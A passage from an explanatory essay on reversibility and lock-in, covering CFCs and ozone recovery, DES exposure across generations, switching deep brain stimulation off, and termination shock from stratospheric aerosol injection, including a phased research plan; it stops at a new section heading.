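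The treaty has made the ozone hole smaller, but the weather affects the hole's size more in any single year, so yearly measurements are a poor guide to the treaty's effect. The 2025 hole was the fifth smallest since 1992, while the 2026 hole was the seventh largest in 48 years of monitoring. NOAA (2026) attributes the difference to an unusually strong polar vortex. The hole's average area in the 2026 season was 9.6 million square miles, and the NASA scientist Paul Newman estimates that it could have been 1 to 2 million square miles larger at the chemical levels of 2000.

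The halt is best judged by the damage it prevented. In a 2009 simulation by Newman and colleagues, continued growth in CFC use destroyed about two thirds of the ozone layer by 2065. When governments acted, most of the potential harm lay in future emissions, so stopping them did a great deal of good, even though the CFCs already in the air had committed the world to decades of thinner ozone.

### A drug that did not work

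American regulators approved DES for use in pregnancy in 1947, based on studies without proper control groups. In a controlled trial published in 1953, William Dieckmann and colleagues at the University of Chicago gave DES to 840 pregnant women and a placebo to 806. The drug did not reduce miscarriages or premature births. Other researchers reanalysed the data in 1978 and concluded that DES had made some of these outcomes more likely.

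Prescriptions fell after the trial, but many doctors kept prescribing DES for another eighteen years. US health agencies usually estimate that 5 to 10 million Americans were exposed to the drug between 1938 and 1971, counting the women who took it and the children they were carrying.

Nobody was looking for harm in those children until doctors noticed an unusual cluster of patients. In the late 1960s, doctors at a Boston hospital treated seven patients aged 15 to 22 for adenocarcinoma of the vagina, a cancer almost unknown at that age. The gynaecologist Arthur Herbst and two colleagues added an eighth patient from another hospital and set up a case-control study, in which researchers compare the histories of people who have a disease with those of similar people who don't. For each patient, they chose four girls born in the same hospital within five days of her, and interviewed all forty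 mothers about their pregnancies.

Seven of the eight patients' mothers had taken DES, and none of the 32 other mothers had. The study was small but convincing, because this pattern was so unlikely to be due to chance. In seven of the groups of five mothers, exactly one woman had taken the drug, and she was always the patient's mother. If DES had nothing to do with the cancer, the chance that she would be the patient's mother would be one in five in any one group, and one in 78,125 in all seven.

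The troubled pregnancies themselves might also have caused the cancer. Doctors prescribed DES to women who had miscarried before or were bleeding, and these problems were more common among the patients' mothers. But such a large difference in DES use was hard to explain this way, and a second group of researchers soon found the same pattern in New York. In November 1971, seven months after Herbst's paper appeared, the US Food and Drug Administration told doctors not to give DES to pregnant women. Some other countries took several years longer.

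Herbst and colleagues could link the cancer to DES with eight patients only because the disease was so rare. About one exposed daughter in 1,000 developed it. Far more had trouble bearing children, but infertility and premature birth are common anyway, and no doctor would have suspected a pill the patient's mother had taken 25 years earlier.

### Harm that kept arriving

Researchers needed large cohort studies, which follow exposed and unexposed people for decades, to measure the more common injuries. In 2011, Robert Hoover and colleagues combined several American cohorts that included 4,653 women exposed before birth and 1,927 who were not. The table gives some of the cumulative risks they found, up to age 45 for the first three rows and to age 55 for the last.

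| Outcome | Exposed | Unexposed |
|---|---|---|
| Infertility | 33.3% | 15.5% |
| Premature delivery | 53.3% | 17.8% |
| Ectopic pregnancy | 14.6% | 2.9% |
| Breast cancer from age 40 | 3.9% | 2.2% |

A single exposure caused harm at different ages. The vaginal cancers appeared mostly in the teens and early twenties, the infertility became apparent when the daughters tried to have children, and the extra breast cancers appeared after 40. A girl born in 1971, as DES use was ending in the United States, turned 40 in 2011. Exposed sons have a higher risk of testicular cancer.

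Researchers are now studying the grandchildren of women who took DES. A female fetus already carries the cells that will become her eggs, so DES in her mother's blood could reach the cells from which her own children would later grow. The review *Are the Effects of DES Over?* reports that in mice, the grandchildren of treated females had normal fertility but more tumours of the reproductive tract, particularly in old age.

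The human evidence is weaker and mixed. The US National Cancer Institute's third-generation study, reported in *Benign and Malignant Outcomes in the Offspring of Females Exposed In Utero*, found no evidence that exposed women's children had more cancer overall. Borderline ovarian tumours were somewhat more frequent, but chance could explain this. These children are still fairly young for cancer, so the result gives little information about their risk at 60.

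Studies have reported more links between DES and outcomes that appear earlier in life. *Impact of Endocrine Disruptors upon Non-Genetic Inheritance*, another review, lists irregular periods and more premature births among granddaughters. An American study of 47,450 nurses and their families linked the grandmother's use of DES with attention deficit disorder in grandchildren, according to *Effects of prenatal exposure to synthetic sex hormones on neurodevelopment*. Such studies cannot easily separate the drug's effects from other factors that run in a family, and it is too early to call any third-generation effect established.

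*Birth Outcomes in DES Children and Grandchildren*, a French study, tried to get round the problem by comparing brothers and sisters. It started from 529 families registered with a patients' association and kept the 74 in which the mother had children before, during and after treatment. The rate of premature birth was 2.7% before treatment, 14.9% during it and 10.8% after it. If DES caused the higher rates both during and after treatment, stopping the tablets did not fully protect a woman's next child. But 2.7% of 74 is only two babies. Women who have had one premature baby are also more likely to have another, and families who join a patients' association may have had more problems than most.

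### A stock that decays and an injury that stays

The five questions separate the two cases clearly.

| | CFCs | DES in pregnancy |
|---|---|---|
| Can anyone halt it? | Yes, by treaty, with some leakage | Yes, by ending prescriptions |
| Does halting remove the cause? | Only over decades | Yes for later pregnancies, but too late for children already exposed |
| Does harm show in time? | Yes, for most of the potential harm | No, not for about two decades |
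| Can anyone undo the damage? | The ozone layer largely restores itself, but skin cancers remain | Doctors can treat some illnesses, but not restore normal development |
| Is halting itself free of serious harm? | Largely, given substitutes | Yes, since the drug had no benefit |

Sunlight constantly makes new ozone, so the ozone layer recovers as chlorine leaves the atmosphere. In Bergen's terms this is remediation, though people have little control over when the layer recovers. DES acted on organs as they formed, during a few months of pregnancy, and had left the body long before anyone fell ill, so no decision in 1971 could undo its effects on a child born in 1955.

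The difference also affects who gains from a ban. Skin cancer risk builds up with exposure to ultraviolet light, so even someone who grew up under a thin ozone layer benefits as it thickens. The DES ban helped people already exposed only by giving them a diagnosis, which let doctors examine them regularly and find cancers early.

But the harm from CFCs as a whole is less reversible than the damage to the ozone layer, because the layer's recovery does not cure skin cancers that people have already developed. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2001) predicted thousands of extra skin cancers over the following fifty years among people who were then children. It described such cases as "'pipelines' of unstoppable consequences", already in place before anyone could have acted on the harm.

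### What earlier evidence could have changed

*Late lessons* collects fourteen histories, including those of asbestos, radiation, CFCs and DES, and identifies the first credible warning in each and what people did with it. It dates the CFC warning to 1974. If governments had stopped all emissions then, they would have prevented the thirteen years of emissions that preceded the 1987 treaty. Assuming those emissions were steady, about seven and a half years' worth of the CFC-12 will still be in the air in 2037. An immediate stop was never realistic, because no substitutes were ready and no damage had been observed, but even slower cuts would have made the later ozone hole smaller. Earlier measurements would have helped less, because the hole was barely visible in 1979 and by then much of the gas was already rising toward the stratosphere.

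The most useful evidence about DES was that it didn't prevent miscarriage. That evidence was available in 1953, and it was reason enough not to take the drug, even without knowing about the cancer risk. American doctors had approval to prescribe DES in pregnancy until 1971, and three quarters of the approval period came after 1953. Stopping in 1953 would have spared the children exposed in those later years, though probably not Herbst's patients, who had been born by the early 1950s.

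Following up the children in the Chicago trial would have been a much poorer safeguard. The 840 treated women had perhaps 400 daughters, and at a risk of one in 1,000, there is about a 67% chance that none of them would develop vaginal cancer. Infertility among the daughters would have stood out, but only around 1980. Examining them in their teens, in the mid-1960s at the earliest, might have revealed abnormal tissue, which would have brought the halt forward by a few years.

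The European Environment Agency's preface concludes from the histories that a lack of political will delayed action even more than a lack of trusted information. This fits DES, where the decisive trial had been in print for eighteen years before action was taken, though doctors were as much at fault as politicians. It fits CFCs less well, since governments moved fast once they knew about the ozone hole.

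The agency also picked hazards that turned out to be real, which makes every early warning in the collection look like one that people should have heeded. Its second volume, in 2013, addressed this selection problem. Steffen Foss Hansen and Joel Tickner examined 88 supposed false alarms and judged that in only four had governments regulated a risk that proved not to exist. That suggests needless bans are uncommon, though it cannot show how many of the warnings that governments ignored were wrong.

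## A brain implant that can be turned off

An off switch could not have helped the children exposed to DES, because the drug had injured them before they were born. Deep brain stimulation seems much better suited to one. A surgeon places thin electrodes deep in the brain and runs wires under the skin to a pulse generator, usually in the chest. The generator sends electrical pulses to the targeted area while it is on, and a doctor can adjust or stop them without operating again.

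Doctors mainly use the treatment for movement disorders that drugs no longer control well. These include Parkinson's disease, severe tremor and dystonia, in which muscles contract involuntarily and twist the body. Stahl, Cabrera and Gibb (2017) explain in *Should DBS for Psychiatric Disorders be Considered a Form of Psychosurgery?* that American regulators have also allowed it for obsessive-compulsive disorder, under an exemption that does not require proof of effectiveness. Researchers have tried it for depression, anorexia and addiction. Nobody knows exactly how it works. Meier and D'Sa (2025) describe one hypothesis in *On/Off-Discrepancies in medical decision-making*, which is that the current inhibits the neurons around the electrode. This would make the treatment a kind of temporary lesion.

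### Why doctors call it reversible

Doctors are comparing the implant with older operations that permanently destroy brain tissue. The medical review *Deep brain stimulation, lesioning, focused ultrasound* lists reversibility among the advantages of stimulation and states that surgeons can remove the device without causing permanent neurological damage.

In Parkinson's disease, trials found that stimulation had fewer adverse effects than lesions and improved patients' functioning more. Pugh could find no published trial comparing the two in psychiatry, so the case for stimulation there depends much more on its reversibility.

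However, the effect of destroying tissue can wear off, even though the destruction is irreversible. *The role of pallidotomy in the precision medicine era* describes dystonia patients whose surgeons had destroyed part of the globus pallidus, a brain region that helps control movement. The lesion was still visible in every patient who had a late scan, but the benefit tended to fade after six months. Of 14 patients who had dangerous episodes of severe dystonia before the operation, seven had them again.

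### What ends when the current stops

Many effects of stimulation, including unwanted changes in mood or speech, end soon after the implant is switched off. Meier and D'Sa say this can take up to a few hours.

Other effects take longer to fade. *Reappearance of Symptoms after GPi‐DBS Discontinuation in Cervical Dystonia* (Honkanen, Korpela and colleagues, 2021) describes 12 patients with neck dystonia whose stimulators were switched off after an average of 2.8 years of use. With the current on, symptoms were 67% milder than before surgery. Within about half an hour of switch-off, the improvement had shrunk to 27%, and after two days to 4%. The researchers think the improvement shrank quickly at first because the current no longer acted directly on brain signals, then more slowly as the changes it had produced in brain circuits faded.

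Patients varied widely around these averages. One had a severity score of 17 before surgery, 0 with the current on and only 2 after two days without it. Another went from 15 before surgery to 0 with the current on. Within minutes of switch-off, that patient was briefly worse than before surgery, with a score of 28, and asked the researchers to turn the current back on.

### What stays

The operation itself can do lasting harm. A blood clot in the brain permanently disables about two patients in 100 and kills fewer than one in 100, according to a Cambridge hospital's consent form reprinted in *Unexpected Complications of Novel Deep Brain Stimulation Treatments* (Maslen, Cheeran and colleagues, 2017). Inserting the electrodes damages a little tissue even when nothing goes wrong, and post-mortem studies have found scarring around them. Pugh notes that this damage has no known effect on the wellbeing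 of most patients.

Long-term stimulation may change the brain in ways that persist after the implant is turned off. Ruge, Cif and colleagues (2011), in *Shaping reversibility?*, studied ten people with an inherited dystonia who had received stimulation for at least 4.5 years. When the researchers turned it off for two days, the patients' average condition did not change, though individuals varied widely. The researchers suggested that years of stimulation had reorganised the motor system.

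Two days is a short test, but *Long-Term Clinical Outcome of Internal Globus Pallidus Deep Brain Stimulation for Dystonia* reports five patients who stopped stimulation a median of 76 months after implantation and kept their benefit, with a median follow-up of 18 months. Doctors had chosen four of them because they had been doing well for a long time, so the five cases are weak evidence about the average patient. In a later paper, *Longterm deep brain stimulation withdrawal* (2014), Ruge and colleagues found large changes in the excitability of patients' motor circuits after switch-off. The patients' symptoms had not returned, but the researchers warned that they might.

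Comparing Honkanen's patients with Ruge's does not establish that the off switch loses its effect after about four years. Honkanen's patients had used stimulation for less time, but they also had a different form of dystonia. Within Honkanen's small group, being younger predicted a slower return of symptoms, but longer treatment did not.

Brain stimulation can cause lasting harm as well as lasting benefit. Maslen and colleagues describe an Oxford programme, begun in 2007, that treated severe chronic pain by stimulating the anterior cingulate cortex, a region involved in how unpleasant pain feels. Surgeons had long destroyed tissue there to relieve pain in terminally ill patients. The programme offered stimulation to people who were not dying, partly because its surgeons considered the side effects reversible.

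Each patient first tried the current for a week. Of 16 patients treated from late 2011 onwards, 14 felt a benefit and went on to full implantation. About 18% of the programme's patients developed seizure-like events after 12 to 60 months of stimulation, according to *Applying a Sensing-Enabled System for Ensuring Safe Anterior Cingulate Deep Brain Stimulation*. The week-long trial was far too short to reveal this risk. Doctors at Oxford and elsewhere treated the seizure-like events over two years before the team halted the programme and asked for a review in 2014.

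The reviewers examined four patients. In two, seizures began only above a certain strength of current, but that threshold kept falling until any safe setting gave too little pain relief. Both patients turned their stimulators off, and Maslen and colleagues concluded that the seizures had depended on the current. The other two refused to have the current turned down or could not bear it. Their seizures became more frequent and more severe, and the doctors diagnosed new epilepsy, which continued despite medication and with the stimulator off. Both resumed stimulation at their own request after doctors had treated the seizures.

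Four patients are too few to prove that turning the current down early prevents epilepsy, and nobody yet knew whether the epilepsy would be lifelong. Still, the first two patients had a warning while the switch could help them, though using it brought back their pain.

### When stimulation stops suddenly

Stimulators also stop when a battery runs out or an infection forces surgeons to remove parts. In people with Parkinson's disease, this can cause a withdrawal syndrome. Within hours or days, the patient becomes rigid and almost unable to move, often with fever, confusion and trouble swallowing, and the usual drugs may not help.

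Ömercikoğlu Özden, Durmaz Çelik and colleagues (2026) reviewed the records of 210 patients in *Retrospective Multicenter Analysis of Withdrawal Syndrome in Parkinson's Disease Patients After Cessation*. The implant's battery had run out in 28 patients. Most of them had at worst a temporary worsening of movement, but three needed intensive care. The researchers give the rate as 1.4%, which is out of all 210 patients. Among the 28 who lost stimulation, it was about 11%.

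Longer interruptions may be more dangerous. *Akinetic crisis and withdrawal syndromes*, a German guideline by Pötter-Nerger, Löhle and Höglinger (2024), cites a hospital where surgeons had to remove parts of the implant from 15 of 434 patients because of infection. Those 15 went without stimulation for two to three months. Twelve could wait at home, though their movement was much worse. Three developed the withdrawal syndrome, and two of them died.

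The suspected risk factors include more than five years of stimulation, more than 15 years of disease and an excellent response that allowed doctors to keep drug doses low. If these hold up in larger studies, the patients whom the implant has helped most and longest are among those least able to do without it. One hypothesis is that the brain comes to depend on the stimulation. The disease also progresses while stimulation controls its symptoms, so switching the implant off after ten years can't return someone to their condition before surgery, just as ending an artificial cooling of the planet would expose the warming it had masked.

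The main treatment is to restart stimulation. Surgeons normally wait at least six weeks after an infection before putting in new parts, but in five patients with the syndrome they implanted a generator on the other side of the chest after an average of 23 days. All five survived and regained independence in daily life. The guideline recommends checking batteries every three to six months to prevent the emergency.

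*A Decade of Progress in Deep Brain Stimulation of the Subcallosal Cingulate* describes a small trial in patients with depression who had recovered on stimulation. Four of five stayed well during three months of real stimulation, but only two did during a sham period. In another case, a 27-year-old patient who had used the implant for two years grew worse when the battery ran out and improved once doctors replaced the battery.

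### Whether it counts as psychosurgery

Stahl and colleagues argue that psychiatric stimulation is a form of psychosurgery (brain surgery for mental illness) and should be subject to the same rules. Surgeons carried out more than 60,000 such operations between 1936 and 1956, many of them lobotomies, and some American states later passed strict laws. Oregon required a nine-member board to approve every operation, and California forbade operating on anyone unable to consent, even if a guardian agreed. Many researchers reject the comparison. The case report *Removing and reimplanting deep brain stimulation therapy devices in resistant OCD* concludes that reversibility helps to separate stimulation from psychosurgery's bad reputation.

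Stahl and colleagues counter that inserting electrodes can cause irreparable damage. They also argue that an operation is psychosurgery if its purpose is to change thoughts, feelings or behaviour, so stimulation counts when it treats depression but not when it treats Parkinson's disease. They want state psychosurgery laws to cover stimulation for psychiatric conditions. They also want a public register of all psychiatric trials, a committee to audit those trials, and ethics boards that know the field and make sure every participant has a doctor after the trial ends.

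The main example is BROADEN, a trial of brain stimulation for depression. The manufacturer, St. Jude Medical, stopped it after an interim analysis put the chance of success at no more than 17.2%. Stopping the trial did not remove the participants' electrodes, and some participants said that nobody had told them the trial was over and that they struggled to find doctors willing to look after their implants.

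Pugh concedes that the treatment is not wholly reversible but thinks this proves little unless its irreversible effects matter as much as those of destroying tissue, which Pugh says Stahl and colleagues do not show. Pugh adds that the lasting changes Ruge and colleagues found were beneficial and followed years of use, which gives patients time to stop first. That answer works less well for the Oxford epilepsy, which was harmful and appeared within two years. Pugh, who co-authored the Oxford paper, mentions those cases but does not weigh them in the reply.

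Pugh admits that reversibility has both advantages and drawbacks for wellbeing, since a lesion that worked would give a permanent benefit without a device to maintain. The stronger argument for reversibility is about autonomy. Someone with a stimulator can experience the treatment before deciding whether to continue, which matters when it may change their mood or values in ways they could not have imagined beforehand.

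Pugh argues that stimulation is preferable to lesions, other things being equal. That could be true even if Stahl and colleagues are right about safeguards. Their case rests mostly on concerns about desperate patients, doubtful consent and poor reporting of results, and even a perfectly reversible implant would raise those problems.

### A choice that patients can keep making

The best-known example of the autonomy argument is a Dutch patient with Parkinson's disease. He could move acceptably with the stimulator on, but he was manic and unable to make decisions about his care. Doctors turned it off, which left him lucid but severely disabled, so they could ask what he wanted. He chose to continue stimulation and live on a psychiatric ward.

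A lesion could not have given him that choice. But once the current was on again, he was no longer competent to reconsider unless someone else was willing to switch it off and ask him. Meier and D'Sa propose that when a patient with a stimulator faces a later medical decision, doctors routinely ask once with the current on and once with it off. If the answers agree, doctors can assume that the current did not determine them. If they differ, doctors and patient have to work out which is more authentic. Switching off the current to ask would need care if a Parkinson's patient were at risk of withdrawal.

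The off switch lets patients control the current's immediate effects and reconsider their decision to have stimulation. It is a weaker safeguard against harm that builds up over years, and it can't repair a haemorrhage. For some long-term users, turning the stimulation off is the main danger.

Nobody can say how large that group is. The philosopher Jennifer Mundale has objected that doctors lack the long-term data to call the treatment either reversible or irreversible over many years, and Pugh accepts the point. Krause, Völzmann and colleagues (2020), in *Long-term effects of bilateral pallidal deep brain stimulation in dystonia*, started with 36 patients who had surgery between 2000 and 2007 and followed some of them for 8 to 16 years, though they too called such data sparse. Following people whose stimulators stay on also doesn't answer Mundale's question, because the current has to be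 off for longer than two days to learn which effects remain. The lack of data matters most in psychiatry, where illness usually begins much earlier in life than Parkinson's disease and a patient might use an implant for decades. The register that Stahl and colleagues propose could help if doctors also recorded what happened to patients who stopped stimulation.

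## Cooling the planet with particles that soon fall out

Some people who have used a brain stimulator for years can no longer safely do without it. Spraying reflective particles into the upper atmosphere, a proposed way to slow global warming, could leave the whole planet similarly dependent. Supporters point out that the particles would soon fall out, so people could quickly end a programme that went wrong. But the greenhouse gases would remain, so the warming that the particles had offset would return.

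Researchers call the proposal stratospheric aerosol injection. In the usual version, high-flying aircraft release sulphur dioxide gas, which turns into tiny sulphate droplets that winds spread around the globe. The droplets reflect a little sunlight back into space, as those from a large volcanic eruption do. Parker and Irvine (2018), in *The Risk of Termination Shock From Solar Geoengineering*, assume that a very large programme would cost about 50 billion dollars for equipment and 12.5 billion a year to run, in line with the highest estimates at the time.

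### Why a short lifetime is attractive

Sulphur pollution from burning fossil fuels stays in the lower atmosphere for only days or weeks before it falls as acid rain. In the stratosphere, sulphate typically lasts 12 to 18 months (Roberts, 2026, *Should we block some sunlight to cool the planet?*). Parker and Irvine use a round figure of one year, estimated from volcanic eruptions, for the amount to fall to 37% of its starting level. At that rate, 92% of the droplets would remain a month after the last flight, half after about eight months and 5% after three years. By comparison, 97% of the CFC-12 in the air would remain three years after emissions ended.

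If the flights stopped, the particles would therefore be almost gone within a few years. That would help if they turned out, for instance, to be slowing the recovery of the ozone layer. A programme that had run for only a year or two would also have held back little warming, so ending it would be easy and fairly safe.

### What a sudden stop would do

Suppose greenhouse gases are warming the world by 0.2°C a decade, and a programme grows just fast enough to cancel that warming. After 50 years the temperature hasn't changed, and the droplets are masking 1°C of warming. If the flights then stop for good, the world warms rapidly, which researchers call termination shock.

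To estimate how fast the warming would return, Parker and Irvine use simulations of how temperature responds to an abrupt change in the Earth's energy balance. About a quarter of the eventual temperature change comes within a year, half within a decade and three quarters within a century. If a programme masking 1°C of warming stopped, the planet would therefore warm by about 0.5°C in the first decade, on top of the 0.2°C that greenhouse gases would add anyway.

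| Warming masked at the stop | Rebound in the next decade | Total warming in that decade | Multiple of the usual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4°C | 0.2°C | 0.4°C | 2 |
| 1°C | 0.5°C | 0.7°C | 3.5 |
| 2°C | 1°C | 1.2°C | 6 |

These figures are probably too low for a programme that had grown gradually. The deep ocean takes centuries to adjust, so it would not have cooled fully when the programme stopped, and more of the masked warming would return early. In the simulation in SRM360's *What Is Termination Shock?* (2026), temperatures take about a decade to climb back towards the level they would have reached without the programme. If most of the masked warming returned that quickly, the total in the middle row would be about 1°C.

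The shock compresses decades of warming into a few years, which leaves less time to adapt, though the world gets no hotter than the same emissions would have made it without the programme. SRM360 cites a 2018 study by Trisos and colleagues in which species had to move almost three times as fast as under moderate warming to stay in a suitable climate. Land would also warm faster than the sea, which would disturb rainfall.

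Fossil-fuel pollution has already accidentally masked some warming. Roberts puts this cooling effect at around 0.5°C, though estimates vary widely. Some of the masked warming could emerge as countries switch to clean energy.

### Can people avoid the shock?

Parker and Irvine criticise most modelling for simulating only the worst case, in which a very large programme ends instantly and permanently. A shock occurs only if the masked warming is substantial, the stop is sudden, and nobody restarts the flights for many months.

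The first proposed safeguard is to limit the cooling. If people will accept at most 0.2°C of rebound warming in a decade, a programme masking up to 0.4°C could stop overnight. A larger one would have to be phased out gradually. At 0.2°C a decade, the phase-out would take 50 years for each degree masked, so a programme that had grown to 2°C over a century would need another century to end. That rate includes only the warming released by the phase-out. If greenhouse gases were still adding another 0.2°C a decade, the total would be 0.4°C a decade. A slow exit therefore works well only once emissions have largely stopped.

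Parker and Irvine argue that after an accident, war or sabotage, the delay before temperatures rise would give any capable country with spare aircraft months to take over. SRM360 reports a 2024 simulation by Farley and colleagues in which a one-year interruption reduced the cooling by about 20%. The cooling recovered soon after flights resumed. Money would rarely be the obstacle. Parker and Irvine estimate that China or the United States could lose 70% of its economy and still run the programme alone for less than 1% of what was left. They accept that a nuclear war or an extreme pandemic could disable every backup, and that the warming would then make the disaster worse.

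In *The Panglossian politics of the geoclique*, McKinnon replies that these precautions depend on a blindly optimistic view of politics. Countries and companies would have to cooperate for decades, perhaps centuries. If one country made the drones, another the nozzles and a third the sulphur compounds, a disaster in any one of them could still disrupt the system. A state with a complete backup system would hold immense power, so its rivals would race to build their own. Each would then have a motive to sabotage the existing system and take control of the planet's temperature.

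The point about drones and nozzles has limited force because Parker and Irvine envisage several complete systems, any of which could run alone. Sabotage followed by an immediate takeover would cause a political crisis but little warming. The danger is a longer conflict in which each side keeps destroying the other's aircraft.

McKinnon's argument about motives is harder to answer. States have been able to afford deep emissions cuts for decades and have not made them, so being able to afford a backup is weak evidence that they would maintain one. Parker and Irvine themselves mention New Orleans's flood defences and the Fukushima nuclear plant as cases where people neglected precautions against a known danger.

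McKinnon argues that when the possible loss is catastrophic and falls on other people, nobody may plan on the assumption that governments will behave well. McKinnon doesn't claim that the worst case is likely. Parker and Irvine think policy has to weigh how likely a shock is. They agree that the risk of a shock should be a central concern before any deployment, but they are more open to letting a well-designed programme proceed.

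Parker and Irvine's safeguard against a sudden stop, having many countries able to spray, also makes it harder to stop deliberately. No single country can end the cooling, because another can replace its flights. They call this a "double-edged sword", since a region that the programme was harming might be unable to force even a gradual stop, especially if it was poor. They add that even a majority of regions could conceivably be in that position. Once the programme is large enough for a sudden stop to cause a shock, those who want to continue also have a strong argument for doing so, and the result may be lock-in.

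### What would outlast the particles

The dimming of sunlight and the droplets' direct effects on ozone and air quality would fade within a few years of the last flight, but the consequences of those effects might last. For example, if the programme shifted the monsoon, the return of normal rain would not undo the failed harvests or the deaths from hunger.

Ice is a harder case, because a programme could hold the average global temperature steady while polar ice kept melting. Injection at the equator tends to cool the tropics too much and the poles too little, as Petchetti and Visioni (2026) note in *Classifying detectability and time of emergence across different Stratospheric Aerosol Injection strategies*. Other injection patterns might protect polar ice better. Ending the flights would not restore lost ice on a human time scale. Scientists do not yet know how ice sheets would respond to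 the cooling, or whether it would help or harm the large Atlantic currents that carry heat northward.

Political effects could also last. Roberts worries that leaders would use the cooling as an excuse to delay cutting emissions. If they did, the extra carbon dioxide would stay in the air long after the sulphate had gone, acidifying the oceans and raising the temperature to which the world returned after a stop. Researchers in the field generally present the cooling as an addition to emissions cuts, but governments would decide how to use it.

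### Telling a side effect from the weather

A farmer whose rains fail five years after the flights begin will want to know whether the programme is to blame. Droughts happen anyway, so a few bad years prove little. Climate scientists call the time a change takes to stand out from natural variation its time of emergence. Reflective, a non-profit that promotes research on aerosol injection, notes in *Observational requirements for climate monitoring* that time-of-emergence research has not yet focused on aerosol injection.

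A simplified calculation shows why the wait can be so long. If the programme changes average yearly rainfall by *d*, and rainfall normally varies from year to year with a standard deviation of *s*, the strength of the evidence after *N* years is

signal-to-noise ratio = *d* × √*N* ÷ *s*

Suppose rainfall drops by 5% in a place where it normally varies by 15%. The ratio reaches 1, which is weak evidence, after 9 years. It reaches 2, a common standard for a convincing result, after 36 years. If the programme ran at half strength and the change was 2.5%, those waits would be 36 and 144 years. The formula assumes that the full change arrives immediately and that people know the earlier average exactly, so the real waits could be longer.

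A change in regional rainfall that is clear across many simulations could remain undetectable in the real world for decades, according to Reflective's *Climate monitoring under SAI*. In *Timescale for detecting the climate response to stratospheric aerosol geoengineering*, MacMartin, Wang and colleagues (2019) simulated a limited programme and found that in many regions, local changes in temperature and rainfall did not reach a signal-to-noise ratio of 1 by the end of the century.

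Changes that are hard to detect may be small enough to live with, but they can add up. In the example, losing 5% of the rain for 36 years amounts to almost two years of rain, which could matter a great deal to people already short of water.

People could also blame the programme for weather it did not cause, or decide that it was failing when it was working. In *Potential for perceived failure of stratospheric aerosol injection deployment*, Keys, Barnes and colleagues (2022) examined ten simulations of a programme that begins in 2035 and holds the world at 1.5°C above its pre-industrial temperature. The simulations differed only slightly in their starting conditions. Over the first decade, between 10% and 55% of the world's people lived in places that kept warming, depending on the run. Beijing stopped warming in one run, but in another it went from cooling to warming after the programme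 began.

Some signals appear sooner. Petchetti and Visioni describe a 2023 study by Labe and colleagues in which a statistical model could reliably distinguish a world with injection from one without it after about five years. In a 2026 study by Dong and colleagues, identifying which of seven latitudes an uncoordinated injection came from took about two years.

Petchetti and Visioni took on the harder task of telling apart five coordinated plans with the same global temperature target. The plans took 8 to 14 years to become distinguishable, even when the comparison combined temperature, rainfall and sea ice from many regions. The study used a single climate model and three runs of each plan. It did not assess whether any of the plans was doing harm.

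In those simulations, the programme cancels new warming and also lowers the global temperature by 0.5°C over its first ten years. By the time observers could tell which plan was in use, the programme would be masking roughly 0.4°C of warming or more, which is as much as Parker and Irvine think people could safely release at once.

The main difficulty with starting small and watching for harm is that a dose weak enough to stop safely may also be too weak to reveal its regional side effects for decades. A drug trial can test a full dose on 30 people, but a climate trial affects everyone, so the dose has to be small. Governments could hold the cooling below 0.4°C while they waited, but they would have to resist pressure to increase it as the world warmed. Years without visible harm would be weak evidence of safety, as in Liski and Salanié's model when the delay is long.

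*Climate Engineering Responses to Climate Emergencies* (2009) found that a conclusive field test would need a substantial amount of aerosol, sustained for several years. But it suggested that varying the amount in a planned rhythm, and looking for the same rhythm in the climate, could allow a smaller or shorter test. It also predicted that regional tests would produce results soonest in the tropics, where temperatures naturally vary less.

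### A plan to learn before scaling up

In September 2026, Reflective published a plan for finding out whether anyone should ever use the technology. In *A Plan to Answer the Sunlight Reflection Question*, Reflective's head, Gruener (2026), compares the plan to a series of clinical trials, in which researchers learn all they can at one scale before moving to a larger one. The times and costs below come from Reflective's *SAI Research Roadmap*.

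| Phase | Main work | Time | Cost in dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Models, laboratory studies and existing observations | 2–3 years | 30–75 million |
| 1 | Small outdoor releases, about 10 tonnes of sulphur dioxide per flight | 4–8 years | 70–150 million |
| 2 | About 25,000 tonnes in a season, perhaps repeated | 4–11 years | 270 million–1.14 billion |
| 3 | Slowly increasing cooling, with monitoring | Open-ended | Not yet estimated |

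The first three phases would take 10 to 22 years and cost between $370 million and about $1.36 billion. Gruener calls the lower figures minimums because they assume that funding arrives soon and that researchers do as much of the work as possible in parallel.

Two gates, one before Phase 2 and one before Phase 3, are meant to stop the programme from continuing by default. Reflective's *Methodology* proposes that before Phase 2, researchers must have reduced every high-priority uncertainty and the medium-priority uncertainties about impacts. Before Phase 3, only low-priority uncertainties may remain. If the evidence falls short, researchers repeat the work or stop. Gruener wants independent parties to agree on the final criteria and judge whether researchers have met them. This matters because an organisation that has spent ten years on a project is a poor judge of whether to end it.

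The outdoor experiments mainly address how much cooling each tonne of sulphur dioxide would produce, on which model estimates now differ by about a factor of two. Reflective's *How much would experiments involving SO2 releases reduce our uncertainty* attributes about 40% of that disagreement to droplet size and estimates that Phase 1 could resolve about 60% of the uncertainty about size. Together, these figures imply that Phase 1 could reduce the overall disagreement by about a quarter. Phase 2 might bring the total reduction to two thirds. The estimates for both phases rely on a handful of models, and the Phase 1 estimate also depends on a figure that Reflective's scientists describe as subjective.

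Knowing the cooling per tonne would help people choose a dose, but it would not show whether the monsoon will weaken. Neither experiment is large enough to affect the climate. With Reflective's range for the cooling per tonne, masking 0.4°C of warming would take 2.4 to 5.7 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide a year, roughly 100 to 230 times the Phase 2 release. Because the experiments are too small to mask any warming, they are easy to stop, but they also can't reveal the side effects of a real programme. Reflective acknowledges that for many impacts, only deployment can test the predictions.

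The second gate is therefore hard to interpret. If passing it requires observations that confirm the predictions about regional rainfall, nobody can pass it. If agreement between models is enough, Phase 3 could begin before anyone has tested those predictions against the real climate. Gruener writes that people could pause, adjust or reverse the cooling in Phase 3. That is realistic in the first few years, but the regional evidence will probably arrive later, when stopping has become harder.

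The research could also build momentum toward deployment. Phase 2 would need modified wide-body aircraft, ground facilities and daily flights for a season. Reflective's *Aerosol evolution and transport experiment* says this equipment would be close to what deployment requires, and that a decision to go ahead would probably mean governments were seriously considering deployment. But skipping Phase 2 would be worse. *Exit ramps crucial for outdoor testing of stratospheric aerosol injection* found that early deployment plans involved about ten million times as much material as the largest proposed experiments. Going straight from those experiments to deployment would remove the chance to stop at a scale where stopping is still easy.

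### A company that wants to sell the cooling

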